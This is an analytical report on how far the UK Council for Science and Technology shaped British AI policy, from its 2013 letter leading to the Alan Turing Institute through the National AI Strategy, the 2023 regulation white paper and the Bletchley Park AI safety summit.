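# The influence of the UK Council for Science and Technology on UK AI policy

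## What the Council is, and its advice on AI before 2021

The Council for Science and Technology (CST, or the Council) is a group of independent experts that advises the UK Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and technology. Its letters on computing and AI go back to 2013, and it was still advising on AI in 2026. This report examines how far that advice shaped the government's national AI strategy, its approach to regulation, and its policy on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The most important years run from the National AI Strategy of 2021 to the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the public record, the Council prompted the creation of a national research institute, but there is little evidence that its letters influenced policy on AI regulation or frontier safety. People who sat on the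 Council had a clearer effect, mostly while doing other jobs.

### How the Council works

The government set up the Council in 1993 as its top advisory body on science. The Prime Minister appoints members, usually for three years and for no more than six. The presidents of the four national academies, which include the Royal Society, are automatically members. According to the April 2025 version of the Council's *Ways of working*, members receive expenses but no pay and spend about two days a month on the work. Most come from universities or business.

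One of the two co-chairs is always the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who also leads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The other comes from outside government, decides the work programme and speaks for the Council in public. The Chief Scientific Adviser tells members about the government's priorities and how ministers are likely to react, and helps them reach the right people in departments. GO-Science also supplies the Council's small staff. This arrangement gives the Council good access to government, but it makes the Council's influence hard to tell apart from that of the Chief Scientific Adviser.

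The Council periodically asks the Prime Minister what advice would be useful. It also proposes its own subjects, checking whether the Prime Minister is interested before doing further work. Rothwell (2020), in *Providing Science Advice To Government*, a blog post from her last months as independent co-chair, gave the example of the Council's advice on "moon-shots". It followed a discussion that March in which the Prime Minister had said he wanted to make the UK a science superpower. The Council's influence is harder to establish in such cases, because if a Prime Minister already cares about a subject, the policy that follows the Council's advice may owe more to that interest than to the advice.

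The full Council meets about four times a year. Between meetings, small temporary groups of members draft the advice, sometimes with outside specialists, and the whole Council tries to agree on the result. The advice is usually a letter to the Prime Minister from the two co-chairs. The secretariat emails it to the Prime Minister, copying in the Downing Street officials who cover the topic, and the Council now routinely receives a written reply, according to the Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021). The government later publishes both the letter and the reply on its website. The Council's 2013 letter on algorithms, for example, appeared two months after its date.

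### Why so few people notice it

Several of these practices keep the Council out of the news. Its minutes don't record who said what. Members may give interviews in a personal capacity, but they are not supposed to comment on how the Council operates, or on confidential discussions before the Council has approved its advice. The co-chairs can also agree to deliver advice in confidence if they think that will make it more useful, so there may be letters that have not been published.

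*Triennial Review of the Council for Science and Technology* (Brooks, Canniff, Hartshorne and colleagues, 2014), an official check on whether the Council should continue to exist, found that it had a secretariat of about two full-time staff and a yearly budget of £180,000. The Council had stopped producing annual reports after 2005–06. It put its letters online but did not actively promote them, and its links with departments were patchy. The reviewers valued its advice and wanted to keep the Council, but they told it to follow up on its reports and find ways to draw more attention to them.

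The Council's low profile was already a concern in 2003, when Hagan's *New role for Council on Science and Technology* reported that ministers planned to raise it. For the 2021 review, a doctoral student on placement at GO-Science interviewed 24 people who had written the Council's letters, supported them or had to act on them, and again heard that the letters had a low profile. One interviewee said they might have put a letter on a website a year earlier if they had remembered it was public. The Council now runs a blog with news of its work.

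*Harnessing the power of science, engineering and technology* (Browne, 2022) describes a Council that works mainly through private contact. Lord Browne, a former chief executive of BP who had become independent co-chair in April 2021, wrote that the Council regularly met the Prime Minister and other Cabinet members to stay aligned with their strategy and priorities, and that it concentrated on productivity and economic growth. He named quantum computing and engineering biology as examples of young industries that would help. He did not mention AI, although he was writing eleven months after the National AI Strategy came out. One blog post for civil servants is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that AI was the Council's top priority that summer.

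### How to judge influence

Insiders rate the Council's influence highly. Rothwell wrote that its recommendations are "almost always enacted". A year later, a Government Office for Science review of three letters from 2016 to 2018 found a less consistent record. The government had carried out every recommendation in one letter, three out of four in another, and only some in the third. The reviewer deliberately chose letters with mixed results, so these figures are not a success rate. She could not establish that the Council had caused any of the outcomes. Policy documents cited their sources poorly, and even when one cited the Council, her interviewees disagreed about how much the letter had mattered.

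Counting enacted recommendations therefore shows little about the Council's influence, and it helps to sort cases by the kind of evidence behind them. Credited influence means that the government names the Council's advice as a reason for a decision. An uncredited match is a policy that resembles earlier Council advice, although no official source connects the two. Personal influence means that a member or co-chair shapes policy while acting in another role, such as author of a government review. Some of the Council's letters have no visible link to later policy.

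Matches between the Council's advice and government policy need the most care, because ministers were also hearing about AI from many other people, including the AI Council, a separate expert committee that advised only on AI and ran from 2019 to 2023. A match is stronger evidence of influence if the Council's advice came before the policy, was specific enough to make coincidence unlikely, and had not already been given by someone else. A call for a particular new institution is therefore much better evidence than a call for more investment in skills, which is almost no evidence because nearly every adviser makes one.

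The Council's meeting summaries are short and name no speakers. A political adviser interviewed for the 2021 review expected the biggest decisions to be made at the last minute, in a small circle around the Prime Minister. If a co-chair changed a minister's mind in that circle, no public document would show it. "No trace" can therefore mean only that the public record gives no reason to believe the Council had influence.

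In its September 2018 letter, *Reforming the governance of technological innovation*, the Council for Science and Technology asked for a team in the Better Regulation Executive, a unit of the business department, to look ahead for technologies that would need new rules. It suggested the use of data and AI in medicine as one priority, and thought that rules based on principles, and not too rigid, might suit some fast-moving fields. Clark (2018), the Business Secretary, replied that October on the Prime Minister's behalf. The following June, the science minister, Chris Skidmore, announced a policy paper on regulation that would build on the Council's recommendations (Research Professional News, *Government pledges regulation reform to embrace innovation*, 2019). The paper, BEIS's *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, included plans for the Regulatory Horizons Council, a new expert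 body that started in 2020.

This is the best example from before 2021 of influence on regulation being credited to the Council, though the influence was smaller than that credit suggests. The Government Office for Science counted all four recommendations as enacted, but its own summary table shows that officials had paused work on one of the main results, an online guide to help businesses find the right regulator. The Office also warned in the table that the outcomes listed did not necessarily come from the Council's advice. The policy paper dealt with new technology in general, and AI was only one of several examples.

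### The 2013 letter and the Alan Turing Institute

On 7 June 2013 the co-chairs, Mark Walport and Nancy Rothwell, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, about algorithms and data. The Council for Science and Technology's *The Age of Algorithms* (2013) has six recommendations. Five concern skills: properly trained computing teachers, more logic and statistics in mathematics after the age of 16, a national computer literacy campaign, new university courses in data science, and a check about three years later on whether universities and business had responded. In the sixth, the Council asked the government to create a national centre for research on algorithms and the practical use of data science, and proposed calling it the "Alan Turing Centre".

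The Council also said that no existing body brought universities, companies and the public sector together for advanced research on algorithms themselves. The Open Data Institute and the Connected Digital Economy Catapult concentrated on start-ups, and the Hartree Centre on large-scale models and simulations.

Within a year, in the 2014 Budget, the government announced £42 million for what became the Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015. *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), a government case study, gives the Council's letter as the institute's origin. Officials had made a slightly milder claim in *How the Council for Science and Technology makes a difference* (2019), where they listed "encouraging" the institute first among the Council's best-known achievements. This is by far the clearest case of influence in the Council's early work on computing,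 because the advice came before the decision, described the institute almost down to its name, and mattered by the government's own account.

Some caution is needed in crediting the Council with this result. Both accounts are official publicity, and the later one carelessly lists twelve recommendations in the letter instead of six. More importantly, according to the case study, it was GO-Science that drew up the plan for the institute, wrote the funding bid and won over academics and business leaders between the letter and the Budget. Walport, who had signed the letter, also ran GO-Science. It is probably impossible to separate the Council's influence from that of the Chief Scientific Adviser's office, though the letter alone seems unlikely to have been enough. Interviewees in the 2021 review thought that advice had more influence when somebody championed it after publication, as clearly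 happened here.

The Turing case is also a poor guide to the Council's power over AI rules. A government can found an institute with one spending decision and an office willing to do the administrative work, and hardly anyone loses by it. Regulation involves many departments and regulators. It also forces a choice between protecting people and leaving companies free to experiment, and scientists have no special authority to make that choice for ministers. The 2021 interviews support this distinction, since recommendations did best where a single team could carry them out, and people struggled with those that needed many bodies to act together.

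In the 2013 letter, the Council told the Prime Minister to prepare for the challenges that algorithms would bring for policy and regulation, including citizens' privacy and rights, and it wanted the new centre to advise policymakers on such questions. But none of the six recommendations proposed a rule, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the letter.

### The 2016 letter on robotics and AI

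In *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)*, Walport and Rothwell (2016) told the new Prime Minister, Theresa May, on 21 October that the UK had missed its chance with industrial robots but could still lead in the next wave. They wanted the government to pick a few challenge areas and run them like the competitions held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but with a more civilian focus. They thought health and social care was a promising area, along with hazardous environments such as nuclear sites. They also asked for more facilities where companies could try out robots and get advice, and for more people with advanced skills. These people would come mainly through a larger doctoral training programme at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, where up to ten people were competing for each place.

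May's reply, dated 30 November, was a few short paragraphs long (10 Downing Street, 2016). *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, had already covered many of the same topics. It came out on 12 October, nine days before the Council's letter.

| Walport and Rothwell, 21 October | 10 Downing Street, 30 November | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 12 October |
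|---|---|---|
| Challenge areas on the DARPA model | Mentions healthcare and hazardous environments as promising uses; promises no challenges | Proposes no challenge programme, but quotes a 2014 robotics strategy that had raised "Grand Challenges" |
| More test and demonstration facilities | Nothing | A national robotics institute, or a Catapult centre to link research and business |
| More doctoral training; a study of the need for systems engineers | General support for science, computing and digital skills; nothing on doctoral places | Evidence of a shortage of systems engineers and of oversubscribed doctoral centres; a call for a government Digital Strategy |

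May's reply to the Council did not address facilities, and on skills it listed things the government was already doing. She cited the MPs' report when discussing the case for a national strategy. She also promised a fuller response in due course. The letter's web page, the Council for Science and Technology's *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (2016), shows that officials added her short reply on 19 December 2016, and it lists no later one. The MPs received a formal government response on 16 January 2017, which Parliament lists as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). The difference is partly procedural, because governments routinely answer select committees, but the MPs still got a fuller public record of what the government thought of their advice.

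The letter was also not very original. Walport and Rothwell acknowledged that the 2014 strategy, written by a group of academics and industrialists, had already made a similar recommendation on challenge areas. Research funders had told the MPs that the country needed a robotics institute or a Catapult before the Council wrote to May about facilities. The Council added the DARPA model. Its earlier work had reached further through the MPs, who quoted its 2015 estimate that 80% of the money for UK research on robotics and autonomous systems came from the European Union.

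Some later programmes loosely match the 2016 letter, but there is little evidence that it influenced them. The Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which paid for research on set problems from 2017, backed work on robots for extreme environments and on healthy ageing. But the Government Office for Science lists the ageing programme under a different Council letter, sent in October 2017, on technology and care. When officials listed the Council's best-known achievements in 2019, they did not include the robotics letter among their three examples, and they mentioned robotics and AI only as a subject the Council had written about. The industrial strategy of 2017 is also weak evidence of the letter's influence, because the government had told the MPs before the Council wrote that it meant to use the strategy to advance robotics.

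The MPs' advice on governing AI went much further than the Council's. They thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation, but recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute to draw up principles and advise the government on any limits needed. They also discussed bias, accountability and whether people could check that a system worked as intended. In its letter, the Council warned that workers would lose jobs and need retraining, but it made no recommendation on ethics, safety or regulation.

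## The National AI Strategy and the white paper, 2021 to March 2023

By 2021 ministers were preparing a national AI strategy, while the Council for Science and Technology (CST) was writing to them about the funding and organisation of British science. The government published the National AI Strategy that September, and officials named the AI Council as a source of advice. The AI white paper, published in March 2023, left AI to existing regulators guided by shared principles. For advice on the white paper, officials mostly named Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Vallance co-chaired the CST, but he had reviewed technology regulation for the government in a different capacity.

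### The superpower letter of June 2021

On 14 June 2021 Vallance and Lord Browne, the co-chairs, wrote to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, about making the UK a science and technology superpower by 2030. Johnson had put much the same ambition to the Council the year before. The Council for Science and Technology's *The UK as a science and technology superpower* (2021) deals mainly with funding and organisation. The co-chairs wanted investment in science, engineering and technology to rise by at least half, with the share from business rising from 55% to 75%. They asked the government to meet its research spending target of 2.4% of GDP within that parliament and to plan for 3%. They also wanted more public money for the later stages of development, and one clear owner for skills policy across departments.

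AI does not appear in any of the letter's nine recommendations. The closest reference is in the last one, where the co-chairs wanted the UK to explore "the deep implications of data science and digital technologies" with other countries and develop standards that fitted its values. Their example of an ethical debate the UK should lead was human reproduction.

The Council may have influenced AI policy indirectly. It told ministers that the UK could not lead in everything, and that they had to choose where to lead and where to be a "fast follower". The government then listed AI as one of seven technology families in the Innovation Strategy that summer, and as one of five critical technologies in the Science and Technology Framework of March 2023. But the Council had not told ministers to pick AI, which would very likely have been on any such list anyway.

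Johnson soon set up a cabinet committee, the National Science and Technology Council, as the co-chairs had recommended. But in the same letter they "welcome" the proposal for such a committee, so the idea was already going around government. They added a set of principles for how the committee should make its choices. A note of a discussion with business leaders, the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Meeting of FTSE 100 Companies with Andrew McCosh, Deputy National Technology Adviser* (2022), records that the committee had met once by January 2022 and had settled on four goals, one of them a digital and data-driven economy. It also records a reminder, probably needed because the names were so similar, that the new body had executive responsibility and the CST only gave advice.

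In the same reorganisation, Vallance also became National Technology Adviser, with McCosh as his deputy and head of a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy. This gave the Council a direct route into government. McCosh attended its meeting in June 2022. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary, 15 and 16 June 2022* (2022) records that members heard about the office's work and the government's consideration of their earlier recommendations. It does not list the recommendations or their outcomes.

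Johnson answered on 23 September 2021, the day after the National AI Strategy came out. His reply, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister's response to recent CST letters* (2021), covers several letters that the Council had sent him on 14 June and that he had discussed with it on 1 July. He called the Council's advice "invaluable" and pointed to the Innovation Strategy and a coming white paper on regional inequality, but he did not commit to any particular recommendation or mention AI. A short letter of thanks is weak evidence either way, though it would have been an obvious place to mention any part the Council had played in the AI strategy.

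On the day Johnson replied, the Council sent him another letter, which he had asked for in July. The Council for Science and Technology's *Letter to the Prime Minister on investment in innovative science and technology* (2021) deals with companies that need more than £100 million to grow. Its main example compares two firms that make software for self-driving vehicles. Oxbotica, from Oxford, had raised $114.5 million, while Aurora, from California, had raised $1.1 billion. Paul Newman, a co-founder of Oxbotica, was among the members who helped with the advice. The Council used this AI industry as an example of British investors being too timid. It proposed a specialist public fund and better training for investors, but gave no advice on what the vehicles should be allowed to do.

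### Whose advice went into the National AI Strategy

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to invest in research, skills and computing power, to spread AI through the economy, and to govern AI. The CST does not appear in the text, while the AI Council appears 19 times, counting the heading of a box about its work.

The National AI Strategy states that the UK AI Council "played a central role in gathering evidence" for it, and singles out that body's January 2021 report, the *AI Roadmap*, whose main request was for a national AI strategy. The *AI Roadmap* drew on more than 100 outside experts as well as the AI Council's members, and made 16 recommendations, several of which have recognisable counterparts in the strategy. The Council for Science and Technology's June letter covers some of the same ground in much more general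 terms.

| Subject | UK AI Council, January 2021 | Council for Science and Technology, June 2021 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced skills | A ten-year programme of AI fellowships, PhDs, Masters courses and apprenticeships | A committee to identify skills needs in priority fields; nothing specific to AI | Continued support for existing AI fellowships, PhDs and Masters courses |
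| Alan Turing Institute | A truly national institute with regional investments and assured long-term funding | Not mentioned | Hub of a network of AI research groups around the country; no promise of long-term funding |
| Money for companies | More funds, data and computing power for AI start-ups | More public money for late-stage research and development in general | A report on the funding available to AI firms, due in autumn 2022 |

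The government did not adopt all of the AI Council's proposals. It mostly continued existing training schemes instead of committing to a new ten-year programme, and it left out a proposed online academy for teaching the public about AI. Not every similarity between the two documents comes from the roadmap. The AI Council wanted ways for the public to scrutinise automated decisions, and the strategy planned a standard on algorithmic transparency in government, but officials linked that plan to the National Data Strategy and to a recommendation from the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities. Officials did cite the roadmap's warning that AI firms were struggling to raise money for later stages of growth.

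A few points in the CST's letter also match the strategy, but they look like weak evidence of influence for a similar reason. Both documents rely on "Own-Collaborate-Access", a framework for deciding whether the UK should build a technology itself, develop it with allies or make sure it can buy it. The Council had endorsed this framework, but the government had already published it in the Integrated Review, its 2021 statement of foreign and security policy. The Council also wanted Britain to help set international technical standards, and the strategy includes plans for an AI Standards Hub, but officials connected the hub with the government's own Plan for Digital Regulation.

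The Council's clearest influence on the strategy came from its 2013 letter, which gave rise to the Alan Turing Institute. The government wanted the institute to act as the hub of the national research effort. By 2021, though, the AI Council was advising ministers on what the institute should become.

Adrian Smith, who led the Turing Institute, attended meetings of both the AI Council and the CST. The AI Council's minutes (2021) list him at its meeting on 9 September, two weeks before the strategy appeared, and he attended CST meetings in 2022 and 2023. Vallance publicly endorsed the strategy at its launch. Think Digital Partners' *Government unveils ten year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower* (2021) quotes him, as Chief Scientific Adviser, saying that it would help the UK "develop and use AI for the benefit of citizens". Either man could have carried ideas from the CST into the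 strategy, but nothing in these records suggests that they did, and Vallance's endorsement is not evidence that he helped write it.

Nearly two years later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a notice about the end of AI Council members' terms, *AI Council* (2023). In it, officials wrote that the AI Council's advice had "played a key role" in developing both the strategy and the white paper. Governments tend to praise departing advisers, so the notice alone would be weak evidence. It is more convincing because officials had said nearly the same in the strategy itself, when they still expected to strengthen the AI Council's role.

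### Where the white paper's approach came from

In the strategy, the government promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022. It published a shorter policy paper in July 2022. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then less than two months old, published the white paper on 29 March 2023.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) sets out five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Ministers did not want a new AI regulator or, at first, a new law. They expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but only if monitoring suggested it was needed. A central team in government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits, including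 unlikely but very serious ones.

Much of this predated the Council's 2021 advice. According to the strategy, the government had agreed with the House of Lords in 2018 that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The strategy listed three options: removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-based approach, or adding principles that applied across sectors. The white paper largely combined the second and third. Officials said their principles built on those of the OECD.

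In its September 2018 letter, the Council had also leaned towards principles-based rules for some fast-moving technologies. The government's approach to AI was similar but did not credit the letter, and the similarity is weak evidence of influence because several better-documented sources supported the same approach. Officials listed the work that supported theirs as the Plan for Digital Regulation, a taskforce on regulatory reform, Vallance's review and a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council. Only the last is connected to the CST, and only loosely. The 2018 letter played a part in the creation of the Regulatory Horizons Council, which falls well short of shaping the government's approach to AI.

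Vallance's name appears seven times from the foreword to paragraph 88 of the white paper, the AI Council's appears twice, and the CST's does not appear. This part of the paper covers the principles and the plans for central oversight.

### Vallance's review

In 2022 the government appointed Vallance to lead the Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review. He led it as Chief Scientific Adviser and National Technology Adviser, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. He published his report on digital technologies on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the white paper. The government's response (HM Government, 2023) covers nine recommendations. The first two were about AI, and the others were on subjects including drones, liability in space and cyber security.

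Vallance wanted a "sandbox" for AI, a scheme in which companies can try out new products with help from regulators. It would involve several regulators at once, because an AI product can easily fall under more than one. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explained that he wanted it running within six months, with support from the forum in which the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance already worked together. He also asked the government to announce a clear policy on how intellectual property law applies to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), because investors and developers needed certainty.

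Computer Weekly reported that the government had accepted his recommendations in full. In the foreword to the white paper, the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, confirmed that the sandbox would go ahead and called it "a key recommendation". Officials wrote that they were taking forward his recommendation on intellectual property, but they put the balance between the rights of content producers and AI developers outside the scope of the new framework. Taylor Wessing noted that the white paper contained no further policy on intellectual property.

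Vallance clearly deserves the credit he received for the sandbox. It is less clear whether the Council deserves any of it. He co-chaired the Council throughout and heard its members' views several times a year, but the government did not ask him to do the review as co-chair, and ministers put his own name on the result. The Council did not propose a sandbox or mention generative AI in either of its 2021 letters on the superpower ambition and on investment.

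The best argument that the Council influenced Vallance's 2023 review is that the June 2021 letter from Vallance and Browne asked for "a clear pro-innovation intellectual property arrangement", which sounds similar to what Vallance later recommended. But before they wrote, the government had already asked for views on AI and intellectual property, and in March 2021 it had promised to consult on making copyrighted material easier to use in developing AI. Vallance did not need the Council to bring the problem to his attention, so on this evidence the review reflects his personal influence.

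His influence also had limits. Sanchez-Graells points out in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, a critique of the white paper, that the government announced its light-touch approach in July 2022, before Vallance's report supported it. The white paper's wording fits this sequence. Officials wrote that their general approach "aligns with" his view that rushing to regulate could stifle innovation, but they promised to "take forward" the sandbox. Vallance gave ministers the idea for the sandbox and a respected scientist's support for a policy they had already chosen.

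### What the Council discussed

Any uncredited influence the Council had on the white paper could naturally have come through its meetings with ministers. Johnson attended the June 2022 meeting, about a month before the policy paper on AI regulation was published. Members talked to him about finance for growing companies and using government purchasing to encourage new products, and he asked for advice on international partnerships, but the summary of the meeting does not mention AI.

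The Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary, 7 and 8 December 2022* (2023) records a visit from Christopher Hodges, chair of the Regulatory Horizons Council, who told members about his body's new report on regulation that helps innovation. They discussed "regulating for applications and outcomes", which is close to the white paper's idea of regulating the use of AI instead of the technology. However, the summary does not connect the discussion with AI. Even if members had AI in mind, they were agreeing with an existing policy, because the government had been arguing for a focus on particular uses since the 2021 strategy.

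Donelan attended the next meeting for which there is a summary, on 22 and 23 March 2023, a week before she presented the white paper to Parliament. According to the Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary, 22 and 23 March 2023* (2023), she described her new department's priorities, and members discussed the science announcements in the Chancellor's Spring Statement. On the second day officials briefed them on the National Data Strategy. The summary again does not mention AI regulation. One of the chairs gave an update on "recent government publications". The summary does not name these, but they could have included Vallance's report, published a week earlier.

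Members may well have discussed AI over coffee with a minister who was about to publish a policy on it, but by then it was too late to change the policy much. The summaries make it unlikely that AI regulation was a Council project, because they mention its groups on engineering biology, international partnerships, space and the creative industries, but none on AI.

The Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary 14 and 15 June 2023* (2023) does mention AI. The meeting took place eleven weeks after the white paper, when Angela McLean had succeeded Vallance as Chief Scientific Adviser and co-chair. Members advised the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, on AI's opportunities for growth. The recorded advice was still about the economy, as it had been in the Council's letters.

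### How ministers answered the Council

Chloe Smith, the Science Secretary that June, then wrote to the co-chairs on behalf of the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Smith (2023) thanked them for their advice and promised to consider five recommendations on investment and seven on public procurement "in turn". She described what the government was already doing, such as extending a public investment programme and taking a procurement bill through Parliament, but did not accept or reject any recommendation.

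Smith's letter does not clearly identify the investment advice it answers. She dated that advice 14 June 2021, which is the date of the superpower letter. The Council's 2021 letter on investment is dated 23 September and has three numbered recommendations, not five. She may have meant a later letter, since the Council agreed in June 2022 to finalise its advice on finance and noted that December that advice on investment had recently been published. Her dates therefore do not show that the Council had waited two years for an answer. By Smith's account, the Council sent its procurement advice on 7 October 2022. Eight months later, ministers had still not said which of its seven recommendations they would adopt.

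Vallance had waited only days for a response to his review. The review had a great advantage over a letter from the Council, because ministers had asked for it as part of a policy they were about to announce, and the process included a formal response. The Council sent its letters on its own timetable and asked for changes across several departments. It had not sent ministers a recommendation on AI regulation that they could accept. Smith told the co-chairs that the June discussion of AI had been "valuable" but promised nothing further on the subject.

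## Frontier AI and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

The white paper left AI to existing regulators. Within three months of publishing it, the government was also setting up a team to test the most powerful models and planning an international summit on their dangers. The AI Council, Rishi Sunak and two technology investors, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, all had documented roles in this change, but the CST has no documented role. Its new co-chair, Angela McLean, was much more involved in the work, but as Government Chief Scientific Adviser.

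### From British models to AI safety

In a draft memo from December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, members of the AI Council warned that Britain was behind in large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. American and Chinese companies were leading investment, and members feared that depending on them would put public services and national security at risk. They wanted the government to build "national and sovereign capability" and to draw up a plan with industry and universities. They also listed dangers such as bias, false information and cyberattacks, but mainly argued that Britain should have its own models.

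In April 2023, five members of the AI Council, led by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, took the idea further. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) listed seven jobs for a national capability in foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The first was to provide a "proving ground" where researchers could test a model's abilities and find its failures before anyone deployed it. The others included helping British companies grow, encouraging public services to use AI, and securing access to the models that national security needed.

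The government had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March, and the minutes of the AI Council (2023) for 26 April show that officials briefed members on it and its initial £100 million. The December memo could have influenced the decision to create the taskforce, but the April paper could only have influenced what it did. Ministers did not credit either. When the Science Secretary, Chloe Smith, thanked the AI Council that June, she singled out its roadmap and its advice on data ethics, skills and regulation. Even without credit, this match between advice and policy is much stronger than any the CST can show, because the AI Council asked for something fairly specific a few months before it happened.

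On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, which would now develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could draw on. Testing had been one of seven aims in Lawrence's paper, but safety was the main subject of this statement. The companies had the Prime Minister's attention as the government's emphasis changed, but the statement does not show whether they changed his mind. In early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

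On 13 June, former Prime Minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague published a more drastic plan through the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed dissolving the AI Council and having the taskforce's leader report directly to the Prime Minister. It also proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test advanced AI and learn how to control it. In Blair and Hague's view, official advisers had missed large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. This was a little unfair to Lawrence, who told the House of Lords that he had first tried to advise the government on the subject in September, apparently of 2022, before ChatGPT came out (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

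Much of what Blair and Hague wanted soon happened. The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June, eight days after their report, Hogarth took over the taskforce in late June, and by November the government had an institute for testing AI. But the report probably deserves only modest credit. Lawrence and his colleagues had proposed testing in April, and the joint statement had given the taskforce a safety role in May. Eight days is very little time for a department to rethink how it takes advice, and the minutes of the council's last meeting (AI Council, 2023) give a more ordinary explanation: members' terms were ending, and officials wanted a looser group of experts whom they could also consult on other technologies. The closest match to the report's proposals is Hogarth's reporting line, which ran to the Prime Minister as well as the Science Secretary.

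At that last meeting, officials asked members where the UK should focus its AI safety research. Members replied that the country should try to influence AI systems before companies released them. The CST had met the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Science Secretary a week earlier, but there is no sign that any of them asked the same question.

### Who ran the summit

Sunak's two representatives for the summit were Clifford, who ran a company that invests in start-up founders and chaired a public research agency, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 8 November, six days after the summit ended, Clifford told MPs that the Prime Minister had decided to hold it "in the summer". Companies were expected to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024 as on GPT-4, the model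 behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and even the developers could not predict what the new models could do. Clifford did not name any adviser or report as the source of the idea for the summit. He had started work in the department only about ten weeks before the hearing, and his evidence does not show that he proposed the summit, which he ran.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries attending, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Nine companies and a smaller group of governments agreed that officials could test new models for the most serious risks before release. Clifford told MPs that this agreement was not binding and the companies could in theory abandon it the next day.

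The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million for that financial year and the next and a promise of similar funding until the end of the decade. Hogarth had told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that the department had only one machine learning researcher when he arrived. Eleven weeks after he arrived, he had ten specialists. He named five members of his advisory board: Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a senior family doctor. None of the five appears in the CST's attendance lists for 2023. Baroness Harding, a committee member, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth answered that he was dealing with the national security risks first and would announce more members later.

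Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared alongside Clifford, listed the organisations that the government had consulted before the summit, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK. The presidents of both academies sit on the CST, but the government evidently consulted the academies directly. When an MP asked who would advise on AI now that ministers were closing some of the existing bodies, Mian pointed to Hogarth, the taskforce's board and people like Clifford. Nobody mentioned the CST in more than 100 questions and answers.

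The MPs were also struggling to influence policy. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow AI bill for the King's Speech, the government's programme of new laws, but ministers left it out. Mian told the committee that the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election, Mian did not know. The committee's requests and the answers it received, some of them weak, are publicly available.

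### What the CST did in 2023

The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary* (2023) for 14 and 15 June shows that Sunak told members about the summit, which he had already announced. He then invited them to stay involved in improving the UK's science and technology system. The summary records no advice on AI apart from what members told the Chancellor about growth. McLean told MPs three weeks later that Sunak had come to meet the members and that his visit had no particular theme. Any unrecorded advice on AI safety at the meeting would have come too late to prompt the summit, but it could have affected the planning.

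The CST next met on 5 and 6 September, eight weeks before Bletchley. Its *meeting summary, September 2023* (2023) does not mention the summit or AI safety. Members discussed forthcoming reports on space and the creative industries, the decline of British manufacturing, and diversity in science. The closest they came to frontier AI was advice on the energy needs of very large data centres.

After the summit, McLean told members that she had attended, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *meeting summary, December 2023* (2024). Members also heard from Professors Zoubin Ghahramani and Mark Parsons about the computing power Britain would need for AI, and discussed the case for a long-term plan. The subject was not new to ministers. Ghahramani had led a review of the country's computing needs, published in March 2023, and the government had already promised £900 million for more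 capacity.

None of the summaries of the CST's four meetings in 2023 mentions a letter or project on frontier AI. In March, the month the government announced the taskforce, the CST was advising the Prime Minister on engineering biology (Council for Science and Technology, *Advice on engineering biology*). The publications featured on the CST's home page cover photonics, climate adaptation and the design of AI chips. The home page features only a selection, and the CST can give advice in confidence, so these sources cannot rule out a letter on frontier AI safety, but they make it unlikely that the subject was one of the CST's priorities.

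### Angela McLean and the members in common

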